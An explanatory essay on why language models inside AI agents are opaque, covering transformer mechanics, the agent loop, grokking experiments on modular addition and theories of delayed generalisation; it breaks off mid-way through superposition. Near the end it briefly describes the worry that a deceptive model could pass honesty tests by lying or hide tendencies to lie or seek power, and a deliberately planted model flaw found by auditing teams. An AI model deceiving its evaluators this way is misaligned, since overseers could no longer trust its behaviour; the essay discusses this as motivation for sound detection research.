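# The black-box status of language models in AI agents, and the limits of reverse engineering

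## What is known and what is hidden in a language model agent

A language model agent is a computer program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model. The model only computes which piece of text is likely to follow the text it is given. The program around it supplies instructions and observations, carries out the actions the model writes, such as running a command or editing a file, and stores notes for later. Software companies now sell agents that write and repair code, do research and work for hours on a single task.

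Although people built these systems, nobody can fully explain why the model inside an agent writes what it does. The model is therefore called a black box, meaning a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose way of turning one into the other remains obscure. An engineer who has the model's files can print every number in them and record every intermediate result of every calculation, so the name is misleading in suggesting a sealed container. Researchers lack an explanation of how those numbers produce the behaviour. They disagree about how much of that explanation they can ever obtain, and the central question in that disagreement is what the network computes.

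### One run of the network

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a few formulas for what a transformer computes in one run, or forward pass. The description below leaves out two technical details, the encoding of word order and a rescaling of the vectors.

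The text is first split into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, a vocabulary might split the surname "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If a text mentions a Mr Dursley and a few words later breaks off after "Mr D", the right next token is then "urs". The network starts by looking up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table. A vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

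A stack of layers follows. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 of them. At each token position $i$, layer $l$ changes the vector $h$ by adding to it:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

The term $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads and the term $f$ from its feed-forward part. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The final vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and all the layers' contributions.

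Attention heads move information between positions. Without them, the network could predict only from the current token, having learned for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

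$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The head then takes the average of the values $v_j$ with these weights, multiplies it by a fourth learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at position $i$. As Elhage and colleagues stress, two separate things are going on here. Queries and keys settle where the information comes from, and the other two matrices settle what moves.

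In the Dursley example, the prediction depends on two heads in different layers. At "urs", the earlier head adds to the stream a record that the preceding token was "D". At the final "D", the later head's query matches that record, so the head copies "urs" forward and raises its probability as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call the later head an induction head, and found such heads in small two-layer transformers without feed-forward parts.

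The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many per layer as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple non-linear function to get its activation. The neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). This operation is easy to describe but hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues left the feed-forward layers out of their models partly because they had much less success understanding them, and called this omission a major weakness of their work.

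After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more learned matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The surrounding software uses the probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of five hundred tokens takes five hundred forward passes.

### Where the numbers come from

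All of this is multiplication, addition and a few simple functions, and a student can program it in an afternoon. The formulas don't specify the numbers in the matrices. No programmer writes these numbers, which are called weights.

Large models have billions or trillions of weights, and researchers don't know how to choose good values for them in advance. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how they instead start with random values and train the model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. After each prediction, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answer slightly more likely, and this process repeats trillions of times. The copying procedure that completes "Mr D" with "urs" arose during training, without anyone designing it, because it improves predictions. Researchers discovered it later by examining the internals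 of trained models.

If an ordinary program such as a delivery app lets its user tip the driver, someone programmed that feature, and its developers can point to the lines responsible. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with language models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers choose a model's architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the model emerge from these. Amodei writes that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". In late 2025, the front page of *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, included the statement that "nobody really knows how they work internally", referring to large language models.

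Amodei's admission may be somewhat overstated, since it comes from an essay arguing for more research on the inner workings of models, and a company that funds such research has a reason to stress the need for it. Amodei is also fairly hopeful in the essay, and would bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers will have a reliable way to diagnose problems from a model's internals. Still, the admission concerns the company's own product, to which it has complete access, and it agrees with the account in Quanta Magazine, which draws on researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind.

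### The agent loop

To make an agent, developers wrap ordinary code around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness and defines an agentic language model as the model plus the harness. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. In its example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in the README file, the document that introduces a software project.

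1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, the rules on which folders the agent may change, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request.
2. The model produces some reasoning and then an action in text form, a request to run the command that prints the README file.
3. The harness runs the command and appends the file's contents to the prompt.
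4. The model receives the whole of the longer prompt and produces its next output, which may be another action.

The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of an action, in this case a message saying that the diagram is in place. Simple requests take a few rounds, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it stops. Each round lengthens the prompt, and a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), so Codex eventually replaces the accumulated history with a shorter substitute.

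Many agents also keep notes outside the context window. Anthropic describes an agent that records its progress in a file called NOTES.md. It also describes its model Claude playing a Pokémon game over thousands of steps. Claude tracked how long it had been training a creature on one route and how many levels remained, drew maps of the explored regions, and recorded which attacks worked against which opponents. After the harness cleared the context, Claude read the notes and continued.

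The weights usually stay fixed while an agent works, so information carries over from one call to the next only through the prompt, the notes and the files the agent has changed. Much of an agent can therefore be inspected. For example, OpenAI has published the code of the Codex harness, so anyone can read it and log each command and its result. How the model gets from a given prompt to the next token is still obscure. An agent repeats that step many thousands of times on a long task, and each result becomes part of the input to later steps. The whole sequence of observations, reasoning and actions is called a trajectory, and an explanation of one forward pass accounts for only one of its tokens.

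### Three senses of "black box"

People use the phrase for three different conditions, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The simplest reason a language model can be a black box is lack of access. Someone who uses a closed commercial model sends text to the company's servers and gets text back. Codex returns the model's reasoning as a summary together with an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Publishing a model's weights removes this barrier, because anyone with enough computing power can then download and run the model, record its activations and alter them, as Shone and Dunlap did with open-weight models.

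A researcher with a model's weights and all its activations has what Quanta Magazine compares to a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron. Yet the numbers "don't add up to an explanation", and they help little in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt. Anthropic's researchers wrote that nobody really knows how such models work, even though they have had this kind of access to Claude from the start.

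Researchers can also explain parts of a model correctly and still be unable to predict the whole. For example, a researcher who has worked out that a group of components carries out a task might infer that the model will fail at the task without them. This inference is reasonable but may well be false. Researchers have found models with many separate clusters of components that all do the same thing, and have seen components change their behaviour to take over the function of a part that experimenters had switched off. Amodei raises a related worry, more about usefulness than prediction. In a thought experiment, Amodei asks what researchers would do if they knew every concept in a model and every pathway between them, and concedes that a gap remains between theory and practical value.

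Engineers also call a method "black-box" if it relies only on a model's outputs and written reasoning, and "white-box" if it inspects the model's activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) uses the terms this way. The label describes the method, so a researcher can use a black-box method even on a model whose weights are public.

### Four tests of understanding

People who disagree about whether anyone understands language models often mean different things by "understand". Four tests make their claims easier to compare.

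One test of an explanation is whether it lets a person predict what the model will do on inputs that were not used to find the explanation. A person can predict well without knowing anything about the model's internals. For example, someone who has watched a model answer ten thousand arithmetic questions may predict the next answer quite well.

Another is to name the cause of a behaviour. It is not enough to find information inside the network. A simple classifier may be able to read off from a layer's activations whether a sentence is about Paris while the rest of the network makes no use of that information. Activation patching is a stricter method. In the version that van Duijn and colleagues describe, a researcher runs the model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, where it answers "Paris", and on a parallel sentence about the Colosseum, where it does not. The researcher then repeats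 the Colosseum run with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run, and computes

$$\text{Effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{Colosseum}}}{P_{\text{Eiffel}} - P_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of "Paris". If that probability is 0.8 in the Eiffel Tower run, 0.1 in the Colosseum run and 0.66 after the replacement, the effect is 0.8, and the activation carries most of what makes the difference between these two prompts. For other prompts the researcher has to check again.

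A third test is control, meaning the ability to change a behaviour as intended without affecting others. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in Claude's activations that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. The model then kept mentioning the bridge in conversations about other things, so the effect was strong but not very precise. Control also does not prove that researchers have found the cause of a behaviour. Quanta Magazine reports that even when strong evidence locates a concept in one part of a model, researchers can sometimes alter the model's knowledge of it by changing a different part.

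The last test is coverage: an explanation should state what share of the model it accounts for. By 2025 Anthropic had identified more than 30 million features, directions in activation space that stand for recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those figures the researchers had found about three per cent or less. But the total is a guess, so nobody knows the true share, and a count of features does not show how they interact. Coverage matters most to anyone who wants to rule something out, because a hidden tendency to deceive could lie in the part that nobody has examined.

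An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the rest, which is largely why researchers who accept the same experiments draw different conclusions from them.

### Five views on how far understanding can go

The most ambitious view is that researchers can reverse-engineer a model in full, finding its features and the circuits that connect them. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a programmer recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

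A second group considers partial tools enough if they solve real problems. Two leading teams have moved towards this view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering. Anthropic's team, according to Lindsey, now gives more weight to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months.

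Others would study models from the outside, observing how they respond to different prompts, as a behavioural psychologist might. They would also work from the top down, starting with large-scale patterns of behaviour before turning to the components.

For agents in particular, some researchers hope to understand the model's actions by reading the reasoning it writes out beforehand. Anyone can read this reasoning, but it helps only if it reflects what actually produces the action.

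Some people think part of the opacity is permanent, because a network may have no description that is both accurate and short enough for a person to follow, or because nobody could prove that such a description was correct.

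## Grokking: a small network whose algorithm was recovered

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining a transformer in models far smaller than the ones inside agents. The best-known case is a single-layer network that adds two numbers. It memorised its training examples early on but only much later became able to solve new ones, a pattern researchers call grokking.

### A late jump in accuracy

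Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the pattern in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, with about 400,000 weights, to fill in the tables of operations such as addition or division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap round after 96, as hours do on a clock, so 90 + 10 = 3. Each network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no information about their size or order. They trained it on some of a table's entries and tested it on the rest.

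In their most striking run, the network trained on half of the division table and got nearly all of those examples right in under 1,000 steps (adjustments of the weights). It did little better than chance on the other half until about step 100,000, and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the grokking delay as the time taken to learn the other half divided by the time taken to learn the training half, about 1,000 here. Power and colleagues chose this run's settings to show how late the improvement can begin, and most delays are shorter.

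The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a different task, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table used for training, removing one percentage point of the table lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, helped more than the other techniques tested. It more than halved the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. The network never generalised on some operations. One was $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, where it failed even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

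Engineers often stop training once performance on unseen examples stops improving. Anyone who had done so here would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated what such a network has learned by the end of training. They trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, to add modulo 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and generalised after roughly 10,000 passes through them.

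The network had learned to treat addition as rotation. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, so that the number $n$ is at an angle of $360n/113$ degrees. Then 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. These angles add up to 477.9°, which is one full turn plus 117.9°, the angle of 37. This is the right answer, since 150 leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the procedure to adding hours on a clock.

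The network uses several such circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, moving from one number to the next takes $k/113$ of a turn instead of $1/113$. With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the computation goes as follows.

1. The network looks up a vector for each input. These vectors contain $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$, the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ on each circle.
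2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these coordinates and combine the products to get the position of the sum. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the angles of the two inputs, the position is:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta$$

3. For every candidate answer $c$, the last matrices compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, using another identity of the same kind, and add up the results over all the frequencies:

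$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The second step requires multiplication. Most of a transformer's operations are weighted sums, but an attention head multiplies the values it moves by attention weights. In this network, both are waves in the input numbers, so the head's output contains products of waves. Two of the four heads work like this, and the other two mainly amplify the waves from the first step.

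The network in the main experiment relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the terms for three candidate answers are:

| Frequency $k$ | $c = 37$ | $c = 38$ | $c = 45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Sum | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The last column shows why one circle would be a poor choice. On the circle with frequency 14, a step of eight is almost exactly one full turn (8 × 14 = 112), so 45 lands next to 37 and scores 0.998. A network with only this circle would give the two numbers nearly the same score. On the circle with frequency 35, they are nearly opposite each other, so 45 loses what it had gained. Only the right answer, 37, gets the full score on every circle. The real network weights the five cosines unequally, so the plain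 sum is a slight simplification.

### How well the explanation holds up

Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation in several ways. They first compared the network's actual scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. With five adjustable coefficients, this sum accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

They then removed or replaced parts of the computation, a method called ablation, and measured the loss. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right answer, so lower is better. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, apparently because the rest was noise.

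The researchers also tested the explanation's claim that the final scores depend on only ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Deleting everything except these ten directions halved the loss. Deleting only the ten raised it from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 possible answers.

This is strong evidence that the waves cause the answers and don't just happen to be present. The explanation also covers most of the network, which is rare. A simple formula in a single frequency fits 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. The other 79 neurons fit less well, and some researchers demand a proof rather than a close numerical fit. But the team could check the network on every possible input, which nobody can do for a language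 model.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, all learned the same algorithm. Each used three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run. An analyst would therefore know which algorithm to look for in a new network, but would still have to find that network's frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the work took a lot of manual effort for one simple task. It does not establish whether large language models do arithmetic in the same way.

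### Clock and Pizza

A few months later, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a slight change to the network can produce a different algorithm. The researchers trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, while others had fixed attention weights, which the heads could no longer use to multiply. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles, so at a quick look they would have seemed to use the same algorithm.

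The networks with ordinary attention used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call Clock. The networks with fixed attention used a different algorithm, called Pizza, which works with the midpoint between the two inputs. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 and the midpoint of 1 and 5 both lie on the line from the centre to 3. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies on the same line, extended past the centre towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and the network has to find the line closest to the midpoint. To do this it needs only absolute values, which its neurons can compute easily. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

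The formulas for the scores on one circle differ by one factor, where $p$ is the modulus:

$$\text{Clock:}\quad \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

$$\text{Pizza:}\quad \left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right|\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The additional factor shrinks as the inputs move apart on the circle. When two numbers are opposite each other, such as 3 and 9 on the clock face, their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the method cannot distinguish the two pairs, although their sums differ. A Pizza network gets round this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues limited such a network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three it was 91.4 per cent. A Clock network with three circles got everything right.

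In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. Someone who knew only the Clock formula might have considered 75 per cent a decent result.

The researchers could move from one algorithm to the other by changing the mix of fixed and ordinary attention, and the boundary between the two was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they switched to Clock. Some networks may combine both algorithms, using a few circles for each.

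Many networks used neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy met the researchers' strict criterion for arranging numbers in circles. The share was 6 to 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or in three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these arrangements for later work to analyse. The well-known explanation therefore covers only some of the networks that can do even a task as simple as adding two small numbers.

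*Uncovering a universal abstract algorithm for modular addition in neural networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) emphasizes what the solutions have in common. The two positions may be compatible, because networks can share an algorithm at a high level of description and still carry it out with different operations. Which level matters depends on the purpose. For example, someone who wants to predict which inputs a damaged network will get wrong needs to know whether it runs Clock or Pizza.

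### Multiplying permutations

Modular addition belongs to a large family of similar tasks. In mathematics, a group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The rule must meet a few conditions; for example, it must be possible to undo every combination. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. So do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters here.

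Power and colleagues noted that multiplication modulo a prime is closely related to addition. For example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, the product of 2 and 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network can therefore multiply by adding exponents. Mathematicians call these exponents discrete logarithms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines how a transformer learns modular multiplication.

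For groups in general, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that includes the one for addition as a special case. It relies on representations, which are ways of assigning a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate $c$ by

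$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is greatest when the matrix is the identity, which happens when $c = ab$. For addition modulo 113 the matrices are rotations, and the formula reduces to the cosines above.

The researchers tested this on a small network without attention that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in its scores. One assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps to produce and −1 to those that take an odd number. The other uses four-by-four matrices. When the researchers kept only these two, the network's loss fell by 70 per cent.

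Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, gave a different explanation of networks trained on the same kind of task. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, summarise it as disputing some of Chughtai and colleagues' findings. In Stander, Yu and colleagues' explanation, the network sorts elements into cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, and combining all its elements with one fixed element gives a coset. For example, the even rearrangements form a subgroup, and the odd ones are its other coset. If $a$ is even and $b$ is odd, their product must be odd, which rules out half of the 120 candidates. A network could use several subgroups this way until one candidate is left.

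In this example the two explanations are equivalent, because the representation that assigns 1 and −1 also only separates even rearrangements from odd ones. This may partly explain why the dispute is hard to settle. A good fit between a network's scores and one mathematical description does not exclude another description that predicts similar scores. The first report on grokking also contained a hint of cosets. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on these rearrangements, the elements formed clusters, each of which was a coset.

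Chughtai and colleagues tested whether all networks trained on a task learn the same features and circuits, which would let researchers study small models and apply the results to large ones. They found that their networks shared a general algorithm, but which representations a network used, how many it used and the order in which it learned them varied from run to run. They concluded that analysing a single network is not enough to understand others.

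### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could see when it had developed. They applied two measures to each copy of the network they had saved throughout training.

The first, restricted loss, is the network's loss when only the five final frequencies contribute to its scores. It falls as the network acquires the algorithm, even if memorised answers still dominate the full network's scores. The second, excluded loss, is the loss on the training examples when these five frequencies are removed. It should be high for a network that relies on the algorithm, but removing the frequencies should barely affect a network that has memorised its examples, because memorised answers don't depend on a few particular frequencies.

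The measures divide the training into three phases:

- Up to about pass 1,400 through the data, the network memorises. The training loss and the excluded loss both fall, and the five frequencies play no part.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, the algorithm takes shape. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall. Accuracy hardly changes, either on the training examples or on the others.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the network sheds what it memorised, and the loss on unseen examples suddenly drops.

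So the sudden improvement comes at the end of a gradual change. The network already has a working algorithm before then, but the memorised material interferes with it. Someone who could see only the network's answers would have noticed almost nothing during the 8,000 passes in which the network moved from memorisation to the algorithm.

People concerned about sudden new abilities in larger models would like such an early warning. But both measures depend on the frequencies the finished network uses, which differ between runs, so the researchers could compute them only after training. Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this problem by trying all 56 possible frequencies, but it still assumes that the algorithm uses waves. They also concede that they cannot predict when the jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, similarly describes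 researchers as typically deriving progress measures from the completed mechanism and then applying them to earlier stages. It describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated these measures most completely.

### Why generalisation comes late

The phases describe what happens but don't explain why the network takes so long to generalize. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and they disagree particularly about the role of weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar, but Power and colleagues had seen their longest delay in a run without weight decay.

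*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still reduce its loss by raising the scores of the right answers, which makes its predictions more confident. This requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore eventually favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces higher scores from weights of the same size. The memorising circuit has to store every example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the generalising circuit's efficiency stays the same. Above a critical training set size, the generalising circuit is more efficient, but the network learns it more slowly, which explains the delay between memorising and generalising.

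This theory led to untested predictions. If a network that has grokked continues training on only a small part of the data, memorising becomes the more efficient solution again, and the network should lose its ability to generalise. When Varma and colleagues tried this, accuracy on unseen examples dropped from 100 per cent to almost zero once the remaining data were few enough, an effect they call ungrokking. As predicted, the outcome did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Close to the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and the network might use both. In at least 6 of 200 runs near that size, the network settled at a middling accuracy, in one case 83 per cent.

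Successful predictions of surprising behaviour are good evidence, and I would not expect a badly mistaken theory to produce them by luck.

Varma and colleagues say the theory's biggest limitation is that it relies on weight decay. They suspect that some other tendency in training has the same effect.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, produced cases that the theory cannot cover. They trained a small two-layer network on modular addition without weight decay. It grokked while its weights grew larger overall, not smaller. They attribute the delay to lazy training, in which a network fits its data with hardly any change to its internal features. With weights $w$ that stay near their starting values $w_0$, its output is approximately

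$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The network then only reweights the random features it started with. If those features suit the task badly, this can be enough to fit the training examples but not to solve new ones. The network cannot generalise until it begins to change the features themselves, which the researchers call rich training.

Kumar and colleagues' theory suggests a way to control the delay, which is to multiply the network's output by a constant. A large constant makes training lazier, and a small one makes it richer. When they varied the constant on the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the delay grew or shrank continuously, and at 0.15 it had practically vanished. But they don't give a formula for how long a network takes to grok, and they say the role of the more elaborate training algorithms in common use remains poorly understood.

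Prieto and colleagues looked for the cause in the computer's arithmetic. After a network has fitted its training data, the easiest way to lower the loss is to scale up all its scores by the same factor, which changes none of its answers. As the scores grow, the wrong answers' terms in the softmax become tiny next to the right answer's. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and in the common 32-bit format, adding less than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. The wrong answers' terms then disappear from the sum, the loss becomes exactly zero, and the network stops receiving the corrections it needs to generalise.

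The researchers confirmed this with three experiments. In the first, they replaced the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, and networks that had been stuck at chance level began to grok without weight decay. In the second, they changed the training algorithm to remove the part of each update that only scales the weights up or down. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then got every unseen example right within 400 steps, with no period of memorising first. In the third, they left the training unchanged but encoded each number more compactly, which made memorising harder. The delay disappeared there too, so it cannot be inherent to modular addition.

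These explanations are partly about different questions. Efficiency explains why the network ends up with the general solution under weight decay, and lazy training explains why it starts learning that solution late. Rounding errors explain why it may never learn it without weight decay. Grokking does not require the weights to shrink, since both Kumar and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues observed it while the weights grew.

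Later papers have tried to connect the explanations of grokking. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training in two stages. The network first moves quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the rich one through weight settings that all fit the training data. Weight decay can trigger or speed up this drift, which is how it fits into the theory of Kumar and colleagues. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear networks, attributes grokking to a poor starting point. Smaller initial weights or larger target values put the network in the rich regime from the beginning and remove the delay. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) speeds up generalisation on addition modulo 113 by changing the network's architecture.

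Researchers can write down the algorithm that a network ends up with, but they still have no agreed theory of why training takes so long to produce it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relation between weight size and the delay as still unclear. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found the same delay in linear regression, which has no internal features to learn, so the move from lazy to rich training cannot fully explain grokking.

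### Grokking in language models

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, so grokking is not confined to arithmetic. But the paper did this under special conditions, which does not show that grokking happens when companies train large language models, and there are reasons to expect something different there.

Grokking needs a limited set of examples that the network sees repeatedly. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers and gave it new examples at every step. With ten billion possible pairs, it almost never saw the same one twice. It did equally well on old and new examples throughout, so there was no grokking. When they restricted it to 700 examples, it grokked. Language models see much of their training text only once or a few times, which is closer to training on new examples at every step.

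Sudden changes can also occur without grokking, however. In the experiment with fresh examples, the network learned the digits of the answer one after another, each fairly abruptly, but most of these jumps appeared only as small bumps in the average loss. In another experiment, a network learned to continue repeated sequences, and its loss fell sharply when it formed induction heads, the kind of head that completes "Mr D" with "urs". A large model learns many things at different times, so its average loss could look smooth even if individual abilities appear quickly.

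Varma and colleagues give another reason for caution. Their explanation of grokking requires two distinct kinds of solution, one that is learned quickly but is inefficient and one that is learned slowly but is efficient. Writing ordinary text takes spelling, grammar, facts and much else, and they expect the circuits involved to vary widely in learning speed and efficiency rather than fall into two separate groups.

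*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) proposes a way to monitor the change from memorising to generalising in large models without a test set. This would be useful because, with a training text of trillions of words, it is hard to be sure that any test question is new. It would not replace the measures of Nanda and colleagues, which could follow a particular algorithm through training because the researchers already knew the algorithm.

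## The view that language models can be reverse-engineered in full

The most ambitious researchers want to explain large language models as thoroughly as Nanda and colleagues explained modular addition. They hope to divide a model into parts that a person can understand, work out how the parts interact, and show that together they reproduce the model's behaviour. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who began much of this research, admits in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that the goal is very hard, and compares it to reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, with no prior knowledge of it. Cells are also hard to understand, but biologists don't conclude that they will never understand them. Olah proposes understanding small portions of a network first, then gradually larger ones.

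Researchers who study networks also have advantages that biologists lack. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, notes that they can silence or stimulate any neuron and test the network on any input. Early work on image models also encouraged them. Amodei recalls that researchers found a neuron that detected cars and traced its connections to neurons that detected wheels. The car neuron became active when there were wheels in the lower part of the object and other visual signals also indicated a car.

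Amodei wants to look inside models mainly because their behaviour is poor evidence of whether they are deceptive. A deceptive model might pass a test of honesty by lying. Amodei therefore wants an equivalent of an MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", including any tendency to lie or seek power. In an early trial at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. In 2025 the company's goal was to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. Meeting that goal would not prove that models can be reverse-engineered in full, because detecting most problems requires less than a full explanation.

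### Why single neurons looked unreadable

When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they found some neurons that stood for recognisable words or concepts. Most had no clear meaning, so an explanation built from them would be useless. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

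*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) describes a possible cause called superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space rather than a separate neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) investigates when this happens in tiny networks trained on artificial data.

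Suppose a network has only two neurons but needs to store three features. It can use three directions that are 120 degrees apart:

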